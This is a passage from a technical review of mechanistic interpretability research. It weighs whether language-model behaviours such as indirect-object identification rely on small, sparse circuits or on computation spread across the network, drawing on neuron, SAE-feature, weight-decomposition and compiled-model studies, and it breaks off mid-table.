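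The factor of 100 in Gemma is weaker evidence against neurons than it looks, because Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows that circuit size depends heavily on which coordinates researchers choose. An MLP block expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and then compresses the result to the width of the residual stream (the down-projection). Elhage and colleagues call the coordinates before the down-projection a *privileged basis*, because the nonlinear function acts on each one alone. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, since one could rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the model computes.

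In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits for subject-verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP neurons, measured before the down-projection, instead of coordinates of the MLP output after it. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Switching to RelP closed that gap, and a circuit of about 200 neurons was then almost perfectly faithful and complete. Even the smaller models in Li and Subramani's study have over 200,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is less than a thousandth of the total. The model and task were the same throughout, so much of the apparent spread came from measuring MLP blocks after the down-projection and from scoring their neurons poorly.

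Only MLP neurons were candidates in this test, so the attention heads kept running and the 200 neurons don't fully account for the task. A small set of neurons can also have many connections. In a search for edges among the top 1,000 neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges, or roughly 100 per neuron, to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Some of the neurons have clear roles. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model must get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question, RelP selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers sorted 23 of them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state.

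An earlier study had found the same six groups in a different model with *cross-layer transcoders*, which learn features that approximate what the MLP blocks compute. The match suggests that methods can agree on the steps of a computation even if they share no units. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand for their meaningful descriptions, which weakens this evidence.

### Units that recur and units that are specific

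Units can be judged on more than faithfulness and size. Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should also be *consistent*, with the same units recurring across prompts for a task, and *specific*, with different units for unrelated tasks. They measured consistency as reuse, the share of units in a prompt's circuit that appear in at least half of the circuits for that task's prompts. Their specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. The table gives medians for reuse and averages for the gap.

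| Units | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur, but they contain much the same components for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the start of the text whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one reason, since two tasks that use different features in the same block will both need that block.

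Neuron circuits are specific but rarely recur. The four-neuron example would produce this pattern, because the neurons with the largest effects changed with the rest of the prompt. The few neurons that do recur can still be important. Each prompt's circuit contained 10% of all neurons, or about 24,000 in Gemma 2 2B, and many of those probably hardly matter. About 2,200 neurons recurred in that model's average task circuit, and ablating them caused heavy damage on four of the six tasks. A small set of recurring neurons could therefore account for much of the computation while many minor neurons change from prompt to prompt, which would fit the 200-neuron result. However, even when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of neurons, reuse stayed far below that of components.

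Learned features might be both consistent and specific if neurons are too fine a unit and components too coarse. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features. The average circuit shrank from 2,242 neurons to 226 features, and ablating the features did about as much damage as ablating the neurons. Average reuse rose only from 9.4% to 17.3%. Most of that gain came from the addition task, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%; without addition, the average rose from roughly 10% to roughly 13%. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. A dictionary four times as large didn't increase reuse on any of the three tasks they tried it on.

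The IOI results hint at the cause. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated the top features for each prompt, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

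That would happen if the model had separate features for "Mary" and "John" but handled both by the same procedure. The recurring unit would then be something like "the name that occurs only once", and an SAE dictionary need not contain a feature for it. The results are evidence against SAE features as the right units, but they don't show whether better units exist.

### Pieces of the weights

Researchers can also choose units from a network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

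$$W\approx\sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece, called a *subcomponent*, reads from one direction, $V_c$, and writes to one direction, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computation in superposition. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents are needed on each input. Training keeps the number of needed subcomponents small and penalizes any change in the output when the others are ablated, fully or partly, in any combination. The finished decomposition had 9,972 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

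In the attention layers, most subcomponents span several heads. One example is attention to the previous token. Head 1 in layer 1 does this most strongly, but most of the other five heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. The same query subcomponent, paired with a different key subcomponent, makes several heads attend to punctuation and line breaks.

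Several heads do similar things but appear to read mostly different information from the earlier token, although the evidence for this difference is weak. If so, they are parts of one mechanism that runs across the whole layer, though a researcher who used heads as units might mistake them for backups of one another. That researcher would see the behaviour spread over most of the layer, while one who used subcomponents would see a single pair of them determining where the heads attend.

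The decomposition also gave very small circuits for individual predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six subcomponents alone raised this to 0.895. Four of them carry the information that the princess is female, and two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun.

The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, and these six subcomponents pass it easily. Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for the most harmful combination of ablations outside the circuit, leaving other subcomponents fully or partly in place. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce the right word, but they don't suppress the pathways that promote other words. A search for a circuit that could withstand such ablations returned 150 subcomponents, and the worst combination still lowered the probability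 to 0.443. The equivalent circuit for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents and shares 95 of them with the princess circuit, an overlap of 0.44.

The mechanism's true size may be neither 6 nor 150. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a test that is too strict can exploit interference from subcomponents that play no real part, and they have no firm answer to how strict it should be. Here the choice of test changed the circuit's measured size by a factor of 25, even though the units stayed the same.

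### What could refute the view

If researchers can blame the units whenever they fail to find a small circuit, no result could refute this view. Finding one isn't enough to confirm the view either, because the right choice of units can make any computation look sparse. In an extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, each input gets its own unit, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is unimportant on all others. Every circuit then contains one unit, but the units form a lookup table that anyone could build without examining the network. A small circuit is only good evidence if its units leave out little of the computation, don't take too long to describe, and keep working on inputs that weren't used to choose them.

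The SAEs in Li and Subramani's experiment failed to explain 6% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. Li and Subramani added the unexplained part (the error) back and held it fixed, so their ablations never touched whatever part of the computation ran through it. Marks and colleagues let their circuits include errors as units, so each error counts as one unit even though in Gemma 2 2B it is a vector of 2,304 numbers. Removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any feature circuit could be. The computation that runs through the errors might be sparse in a better dictionary, or it might be distributed.

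Marks and colleagues also found that ablating only a few features was enough to stop the model from doing the task, even with every SAE error left in place. Getting the same effect by ablating neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Those few features were therefore necessary, although the circuit may still need the errors to do the task.

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has a similar problem. With every subcomponent switched on, the rebuilt model has a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the 205 subcomponents per token that count as needed, its loss is 2.94 to 3.02, which the original reached after 8–12% of its training. Those subcomponents therefore miss much of what the model learned later.

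Counting units also leaves out the information needed to define them. The model already defines its neurons, so picking one out of the 239,616 in Gemma 2 2B takes about 18 bits. Defining an SAE feature takes two vectors of 2,304 numbers each, one to detect the feature and one to write it back. The 425,984 features in Li and Subramani's main experiment therefore take about two billion numbers, for a model with 2.6 billion parameters. In the larger dictionary, the total would be nearly eight billion. A circuit of 226 features is a shorter description than one of 2,242 neurons only if the dictionary's length is spread over many tasks. The active subcomponents in Bushnaq and colleagues' model take fewer numbers to define, 15 to 38 million for about 28 million parameters outside the embeddings.

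Another warning sign is a unit count that depends mainly on a setting. Transcoders with larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones, and in Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. By contrast, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available increased eightfold. This is some evidence that the subcomponents reflect structure in the network, at least in a model this small.

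Under these conditions, the view makes predictions that could fail. As dictionaries leave less out, circuits should become more faithful without growing much. If the circuits grow with every improvement, the earlier ones were small because the dictionaries missed most of the computation. The procedure should also fail to find small circuits in a network that researchers built to be distributed. If it finds them there too, then finding them in a language model is only weak evidence that the model's computation isn't distributed.

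If this view is right, methods that choose different neurons should choose the same features. Of the view's predictions, this one bears most directly on disagreement between methods. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG and RelP on Gemma 2 2B, and the two methods' reuse figures correlated at 0.92. But that correlation pools components, neurons and SAE features, and two methods can find equally consistent circuits without finding the same ones, so it doesn't show whether the methods chose the same features.

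The connections between features would not be easy to interpret even if the features were perfect. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections that arise because features share weights rather than because the computation needs them. Olah et al. consider these a central obstacle to getting from an explanation of one prompt to a circuit that holds across many. Two methods could therefore agree on every feature and still find different connections between them.

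The 200-neuron circuit does well by these standards, because neurons are part of the model, leave no error term and weren't chosen to suit the task. On IOI, though, researchers have tried components, neurons and SAE features without finding a unit that is both consistent and specific. One such failure can reasonably be blamed on the units. But if new kinds of units keep failing on a task even as they capture more of the computation, the more likely explanation is that the task has no small circuit.

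## The view that the computation is spread across the network

Some behaviours may have no small circuit, whatever units are chosen. If many units each contribute a little, a search for a small circuit can only return some of them, and different methods will return different ones.

Suppose 1,000 edges each contribute 0.0035 to a total logit difference of 3.5. Any 50 of them produce a difference of 0.175, which is a faithfulness of 0.05, and two random sets of 50 have an overlap of about 0.03. These circuits explain the model poorly, but they would all pass a test that only requires the right name to have the higher logit, because the difference is still positive. Much of the evidence for distributed computation depends on whether a circuit has to be faithful or only has to put the right name ahead.

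### The connectionist origin

The idea is older than language models and comes from connectionism, a research programme that models the mind with networks of simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts *local* representations, which use one unit for each thing, with *distributed* ones, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. To store a new item in a distributed representation, the network changes a very large number of weights very slightly. The changes add up for that item and mostly cancel for unrelated ones, so nobody can point to where it is stored.

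A network with distributed representations can still have localized parts. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules to handle things as different as mental images and sentence structures, and called their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A feature in superposition also fits their definition of a distributed representation, yet a circuit built from a few such features would be sparse. A network can therefore have distributed representations without having distributed computation.

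Smolensky (1988) went further in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposing that the concepts people use to describe a task correspond to complex patterns over many units. In his account, individual units interact in simple ways, but the patterns generally follow no exact rules of their own. Only the units can therefore be described exactly, and any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. If that holds for IOI, a procedure like "drop the name that occurs twice" could predict the model's answers well even if no small set of parts carries it out. Smolensky presented this as a hypothesis about human intuition and explicitly left it to others to argue that it is true, so the paper is not evidence for it.

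### Why a short explanation might have to be wrong

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, argues that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Such systems have huge numbers of components joined by weak nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study them through higher-level patterns. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules.

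Their main argument is that if a short explanation could capture an advanced model's behaviour, the model itself could probably have been far simpler. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to work with might take up less than a kilobyte. This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against a small circuit for one behaviour. A model could be a vast collection of small mechanisms, just as a long dictionary is made up of short entries.

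They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago. Unlike the compression argument, this one applies to single behaviours. It doesn't apply to IOI, which a simple rule solves, but it could apply to the many things a language model does for which nobody knows a simple rule.

Rare cases are a further problem for small circuits. A compressed explanation drops the exceptions to a general pattern, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the risks often lie in those exceptions. They cite a study of the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying the units behind one task. Those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved. They also note that removing entire layers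 often changes a model's behavior little. Both findings fit distributed computation, but several small mechanisms for different formats could also explain the first, and redundancy could explain the second.

The forum post *Minimizing components used per input ≠ Minimizing number of global components* makes a more specific objection to circuit searches, which look for the fewest parts that can account for each input. If the model combines hundreds of parts every time, any small set must leave most of them out. For example, if all 144 heads in GPT-2 small contribute to an answer, a circuit of 20 heads misdescribes the model even if it gives the same answer. Such a model could still be understandable, just as people can understand an operating system that may use thousands of parts for one task, because its total number of distinct parts is manageable.

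One reply in the same discussion is that a layer can carry out more computations than it has neurons only if few of those computations are in use at once, at least with the known methods. Hänni and colleagues' construction has this limit. But "few" is relative to the size of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues' model uses 205 subcomponents per token, which is a small fraction of the total but still far too many for a short explanation.

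The objection makes a small circuit weaker evidence of a sparse computation, because the search favors small circuits whether or not the computation is sparse. It doesn't establish that any computation is distributed.

### Many circuits for the same task

The most direct evidence comes from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, in which Chen and colleagues challenge the assumption that each function of a language model has a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism. After one DiscoGP search had returned a circuit $R$, they ran another with an added penalty:

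$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model and $l_e$ is the adjustable score of edge $e$. $\sigma$ converts that score into a number between 0 and 1, which is higher for edges the search is likely to keep. This term therefore penalizes every edge the new search reuses, and DiscoGP's three usual terms stay in place.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced the two accurate circuits described earlier. Their overlap of 0.041 is about twice what chance would produce, and each contains less than 4% of the model's edges. When the researchers removed either circuit, the rest of the model ranked the right name above the wrong one on about 46% of prompts. On eight other sets of prompts, covering grammatical agreement and Python documentation, the paired circuits overlapped by 0.051 to 0.110 and were 91.3% to 100% accurate.

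Although these circuits contain a small share of the graph's edges, each runs through most of the network. The two IOI circuits include 68% and 73% of the graph's nodes, and their node overlap is 0.64, compared with about 0.54 expected by chance. They differ mainly in how they connect the nodes.

Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 0.185 to 0.264 on the same nine sets of prompts. The penalty therefore causes much of the difference between the paired circuits, but they would still differ substantially without it.

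Chen and colleagues then repeated each DiscoGP search 20 times. They also tried ACDC, varying the order in which it visits the heads within a layer, and Edge Pruning, varying the random seed. The table gives the results for IOI. The values in the middle columns depend on the number of runs, so they are best compared between rows for the same method.

| Search | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
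|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, no penalty | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP, with penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.59% |
| ACDC, substitution | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |
| Edge Pruning, task answer only | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |
| Edge Pruning, full output | 499 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |

EAP also returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed, but those circuits did relatively poorly on the task, so the differences between them are weak evidence that the computation is distributed.

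The 20 edges that all the unpenalized DiscoGP circuits share may look like almost nothing. But if 20 circuits each contained a random 3.04% of the model's 32,491 edges, the expected number of edges common to all of them would be

$$32{,}491\times 0.0304^{20}\approx 10^{-26}.$$

Random circuits would also together cover about 15,000 of the model's edges, while the real ones cover 6,560, or a fifth. Of the 805 edges in the last circuit found, only 82 had not appeared in an earlier one, whereas a random circuit would have added about 450. The searches therefore draw on a limited pool of edges, though the pool is more than six times the size of a single circuit. In Pythia-160M, the pool for IOI was about a third of the model's edges, but the circuits were only about 80% accurate.

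Chen and colleagues argue that noise in the search can't explain why the circuits share so few edges. Noise could explain the small number, since if 20 searches each found a random 90% of the same circuit, only 12% of its edges would appear in all 20 results. But noise doesn't explain how each circuit works without the edges it is missing, unless most of those edges are unnecessary.

Most of the edges in a typical circuit seem unnecessary for this test. With only the 11 edges that all 20 penalized circuits share, and everything else set to zero, the model chooses the right name on over 90% of prompts. The other 900 or so edges therefore raise accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues allow that these extra edges may be noise. An overlap measure that counts every edge equally then mostly reflects agreement about edges that hardly affect accuracy. If the only standard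 is choosing the right name, IOI in GPT-2 small has a small common circuit.

### What the proof establishes

Chen and colleagues explain their results with the *Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis*, which is that a language model has several faithful circuits for a given task, with little overlap between them. Despite its name, the hypothesis is about how many circuits exist. A few small, interchangeable circuits would satisfy it, but the computation would then be redundant rather than distributed.

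Their mathematical argument begins by assuming that the edges act additively. On a prompt $x$, the logits of a circuit $C$ are then approximately

$$z^C(x)\approx c(x)+\sum_{e\in C}J_e(x),$$

where $J_e(x)$ is the contribution of edge $e$ and $c(x)$ is the same for every circuit. Two circuits have nearly the same logits if their edges' contributions have nearly the same sum.

The next step is to count. With $N$ prompts and $m$ logits per prompt, each circuit produces $D=Nm$ numbers. Divide the range of each number into bins of width $\delta$. If no edge contributes more than $B$ to any logit, a circuit of $s$ edges can land in at most

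$$K=\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^D$$

different combinations of bins. A model with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of that size. If this number exceeds $K$, at least two circuits must land in the same combination, so the sums of their contributions differ by at most $\delta$ on every logit. If it exceeds $K$ by enough, some combination contains so many circuits that two of them must have a low overlap.

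The last step turns similar logits into identical answers. If the full model's top logit leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, a circuit that changes every logit by less than $\gamma/2$ will keep the same token on top. With a lead of 3, for example, lowering the top logit by 1.4 and raising the second-highest by 1.4 still leaves a lead of 0.2.

The third step does not follow from the second alone. The counting argument shows that two circuits can agree with each other, but both might give the wrong name a higher logit. Agreement with the full model comes from a separate assumption, that the logits of every circuit under consideration are already close to the full model's. The theorem also assumes that a matching pair of circuits with low overlap exists, while the counting argument only gives a condition under which such a pair must exist.

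That condition is very hard to meet. With one edge for each head and MLP block, as in the proof, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits. Even two bins for each number give $2^D$ combinations, so the guarantee fails once $D$ reaches 156. A single prompt has 50,257 logits, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Keeping only the difference between the two names' logits reduces this to one number per prompt, but the guarantee still covers at most 155 prompts.

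The graph in the experiments has 32,491 edges and so contains far more circuits, but the low-overlap requirement is then the tighter limit. For circuits of about 1,200 edges, the formula guarantees a pair with an overlap of at most 0.041 only if $K$ is below roughly $4\times10^{11}$. With two bins per number, $K$ exceeds that limit at about 40 prompts.

Counting arguments like this one cover the worst case. IOI prompts are very similar, so matching circuits could easily exist even where the theorem doesn't guarantee them. The additivity assumption is a more serious problem, because these circuits leave out over 96% of the edges. Linear estimates can fail even for a single edge, as EAP's did on the Python documentation task. The proof also ignores normalization, which can greatly change what a small circuit does.

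### Choosing between two names

A circuit passes the IOI test if it gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", even if it gives thousands of other words higher logits than either. This kind of test may be especially easy to pass in large models. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might not change its output much, because the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right.

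Results from Edge Pruning suggest that the choice of test affects how much circuits overlap. When Chen and colleagues optimized the circuits only for the task's answer, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.064. It rose to 0.340 when the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. On the documentation task, the same change raised the lowest overlap from 0.109 to 0.344.

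Chen and colleagues take this to mean that matching the full output only makes the method look stable, because the method then keeps edges unrelated to the task. That is possible, since the full output reflects everything the model does with a prompt. But a circuit that has to match only the answer can produce that answer in a different way from the model.

If the model's output depended equally on edges everywhere, a stricter test would make the circuits larger, and their overlap would rise only as much as expected from their size. Random circuits of 499 edges would overlap by less than 0.01, so an overlap of at least 0.340 means that particular edges matter much more than others for the IOI output. The documentation task looks less localized, because the stricter test required an average of 3,428 edges, about a tenth of the model, and the circuits were still only 88% accurate.

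Work on a different kind of model gives a reason small circuits might pass easy tests even when the computation is distributed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes compact circuits found in transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. The circuits seemed sufficient, because performance held up when the researchers ablated every neuron outside them, and necessary, because it collapsed when they deleted the few neurons inside. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found small circuits but gives several reasons to distrust them.

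One reason is that the residual stream is rescaled before the logits are computed, which also accounts for some self-repair. Pruning shrinks the stream, so rescaling amplifies whatever remains. If many units each push slightly towards the right answer, a few of them can produce a confident answer on their own. In the replication, circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well when the scaling factors were held at their values from the intact model. Circuit size also depended on the type of ablation. Choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 units when all the others were set to zero, but about 100 when they were set to their averages.

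Chen and colleagues also set everything outside the circuit to zero, so the same amplification could be improving their circuits' performance. This weakens the earlier argument that two working circuits with low overlap are evidence against distributed computation. The argument holds if each circuit reproduces the model's full lead for the right name, but if each reproduces only a small part and rescaling makes up the rest, both circuits could be samples from the same distributed computation.

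### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues searched every subset of the 11 shared edges for the smallest one that still did the task. They found a chain of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain produces the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

The chain probably works because "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" only once. No edge leads to the head's query or key, so the head attends to all positions equally and receives about twice as much information about "John". Wang and colleagues had identified this head, 10.7, as one of those that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, because it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With equal attention, it would lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary" and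 so produce the right answer. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. If this explanation is right, the three edges do the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues use the chain to test whether IOI has an essential core, and they conclude that no edge is essential. Deleting the three edges from the circuits they had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that couldn't use the three edges found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they separated the prompts by the order of the names, the search found accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three edges and less than 3.5% of all edges. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the repeated name comes second in the opening clause, and in the other prompts it comes first.

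However, separating the prompts also makes the task easier. If the repeated name always comes second, a circuit can answer correctly by always outputting the first name, without detecting repetition. The circuits that avoid the core may therefore perform a different task.

The replication on sparse models found a clear case of such a shortcut. Its simplified IOI task asks for the pronoun that matches the first of two names, and the training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 searches that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, 77 reached the required performance. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such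 prompts, so it can't have been using the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues also removed the core edges from the otherwise intact GPT-2 small:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

A method that ablates one edge at a time would score all three edges as unimportant, although removing any two ruins the task. The results therefore support the claim that no single edge is essential, but not the claim that the core as a whole is dispensable. The damaged model's accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model picks the repeated name more often than the correct one.

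The pattern is hard to explain as either a simple chain or a sum of separate effects. In a simple chain, breaking one link should do as much damage as breaking all three. Additive effects could produce a sudden drop. If removing each edge reduced a lead of 3.5 by 2, removing one would leave 1.5 and removing two would leave −0.5. But removing the third edge should then lower accuracy further, and it barely does.

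One of the pairs is especially puzzling. Accuracy is still 99.8% after removing the edge from head 10.7 to the output, which leaves the head able to act only through the MLP block in its own layer and the components in layer 11. Removing one of the head's inputs as well lowers accuracy to 31.6%, even though this head normally works against the right answer. Until someone finds the route for this effect, or at least repeats the measurement, the table is weak evidence for or against an essential core.

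### Circuits that work and circuits the model uses

Running a circuit on its own can show that it is able to produce the right answer, but not that the model produces its answer that way. Proving that many such circuits exist wouldn't show this either. Searching over subsets of a large network is a powerful way to build new computations from its parts, and it can find circuits even in networks with random weights.

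The replication demonstrated this with a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. Pruning found circuits of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy. These circuits needed three times as many units as those for the real pronoun task, but the intact model never does anything like this, so there was no mechanism for the search to find. A comment on the replication suggests that this can happen because a large network contains many important units with opposing effects, and ablating some of them can make the remaining effects add up to almost any answer.

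Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits aren't artefacts of this kind because the circuits, unlike backup heads and the Hydra effect, are present and active whenever the model runs normally. But nearly every edge carries some signal on every prompt, so being active is weak evidence. The relevant test is whether an edge does the same thing in the full model as in the isolated circuit.

In the sparse models, some units behaved differently after pruning than in the intact model. One unit in an IOI circuit had negative activations on female names after pruning, but positive activations on male names in the intact model. Another detected questions after pruning, although its activation at the end of a sentence in the intact model didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. Chen and colleagues' circuits come from a different model and search method, so their edges may change less.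 The accuracy of the isolated circuit can't show whether they do, but comparing each edge's signal in the isolated circuit with its signal in the intact model would.

Their numbers also make it doubtful that the two IOI circuits, A and B, work in parallel as complete alternatives. The circuits share 96 edges, so removing A from the model leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place. If B were a complete alternative, the model should still do the task about as well as before, but its accuracy falls to about 46%. Either the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

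The same result is evidence against the simplest kind of distributed computation, in which every edge contributes equally. In the example with 1,000 equal edges, removing any 50 leaves 95% of the lead, so the model would still choose the right name. In GPT-2 small, removing a particular 4% of the edges makes the model fail. The search was looking for such edges, but it would have found none if the computation were evenly distributed. However, those edges may not be specific to IOI. Some may carry general information that every later part of the network needs. Removing them would then make the model fail even if the computation that chooses the name is spread over thousands of other edges.

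## Whether methods agree when the circuit is known to be small

Low agreement between methods is evidence for distributed computation only if it is less common when a small circuit exists. Suppose a researcher thinks, before running any search, that a behaviour has a 30% chance of being distributed ($D$) and a 70% chance of having a small circuit ($S$). Two methods then return circuits with little overlap ($L$). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the computation is distributed becomes

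$$P(D\mid L)=\frac{P(L\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(L\mid D)\,P(D)+P(L\mid S)\,P(S)}.$$

If low agreement occurs in 90% of distributed cases, the result depends on how often it occurs when there is a small circuit:

| Low agreement when a small circuit exists | Probability of distributed computation |
|---|---|
| 90% of cases | 30% |
| 70% | 36% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 5% | 89% |

In the first row, the disagreement is no evidence about whether the computation is distributed, and in the second it barely changes the researcher's mind. The true rate of disagreement on networks with small circuits could well be high, because noise, mixed prompts, interchangeable circuits and badly chosen units can all make methods disagree. Estimating that rate requires networks whose mechanism is already known.

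### Programs compiled into transformers

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to write it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. The compiler translates each step of the program into a block and places it in a layer after the blocks it depends on. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable.

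One example is the program mentioned earlier that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. The compiled model has two attention layers and two MLP blocks, but the first attention layer and the last MLP block do nothing.

Miller and colleagues used models of this kind in their retest. Under matched conditions, three methods all recovered the true circuit, so they agreed perfectly with one another.

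Compiled models are very easy cases, though. Half the components in the example above belong to the circuit, and even two random halves of a network overlap by 0.33. The models also have no normalization or superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to add superposition by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs now had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compressed model now stored each item's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position. Making the model more realistic had changed its mechanism, so the program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

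### Circuits imposed during training

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) get more realistic weights by training a new transformer to use a known circuit. They start with a compiled model and match each of its components to a component in the new model. During training, they run both models on one input, but replace the values of a matched pair of components with their values from another input. They penalize the new model if its output then differs from the compiled model's. They also replace the values of components outside the circuit and penalize any change in the new model's answer. A third penalty keeps the new model accurate when nothing is replaced.

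Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on 16 of these models and scored each method's ranking of the edges by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC, EAP-IG and a learned mask over edges had similar scores. Plain EAP did much worse, and a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen EAP score 91% of the time. The researchers found that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they were perfect. If EAP and ACDC return different circuits for these models, it is because EAP fails.

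*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitLasso, a method that matched the accuracy of the gradient methods on the same benchmark without ablating anything. It records activations on many inputs and uses linear regression to predict each later component's activations from those of earlier components. A penalty sets most of the regression weights to zero, and the remaining weights become the edges of the circuit.

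Two equally accurate methods can find different edges. Suppose the true circuit has ten edges, and each method finds eight of them and adds two wrong ones. Their overlap is 1 if they make the same mistakes, but only 0.43 if they make entirely different ones, because they then share six of the 14 edges found by either method. Neither study reports the overlap between methods, which the Bayesian argument depends on.

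### What recovery scores imply about agreement

Sometimes recovery scores alone show that two methods must disagree. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench. The table compares how well several methods recovered that circuit with how well they did on IOI in ordinary GPT-2 small. The last column gives the average gap between 1 and the faithfulness of a method's circuits across circuit sizes, so lower is better. All the methods used substitution.

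| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Gap in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
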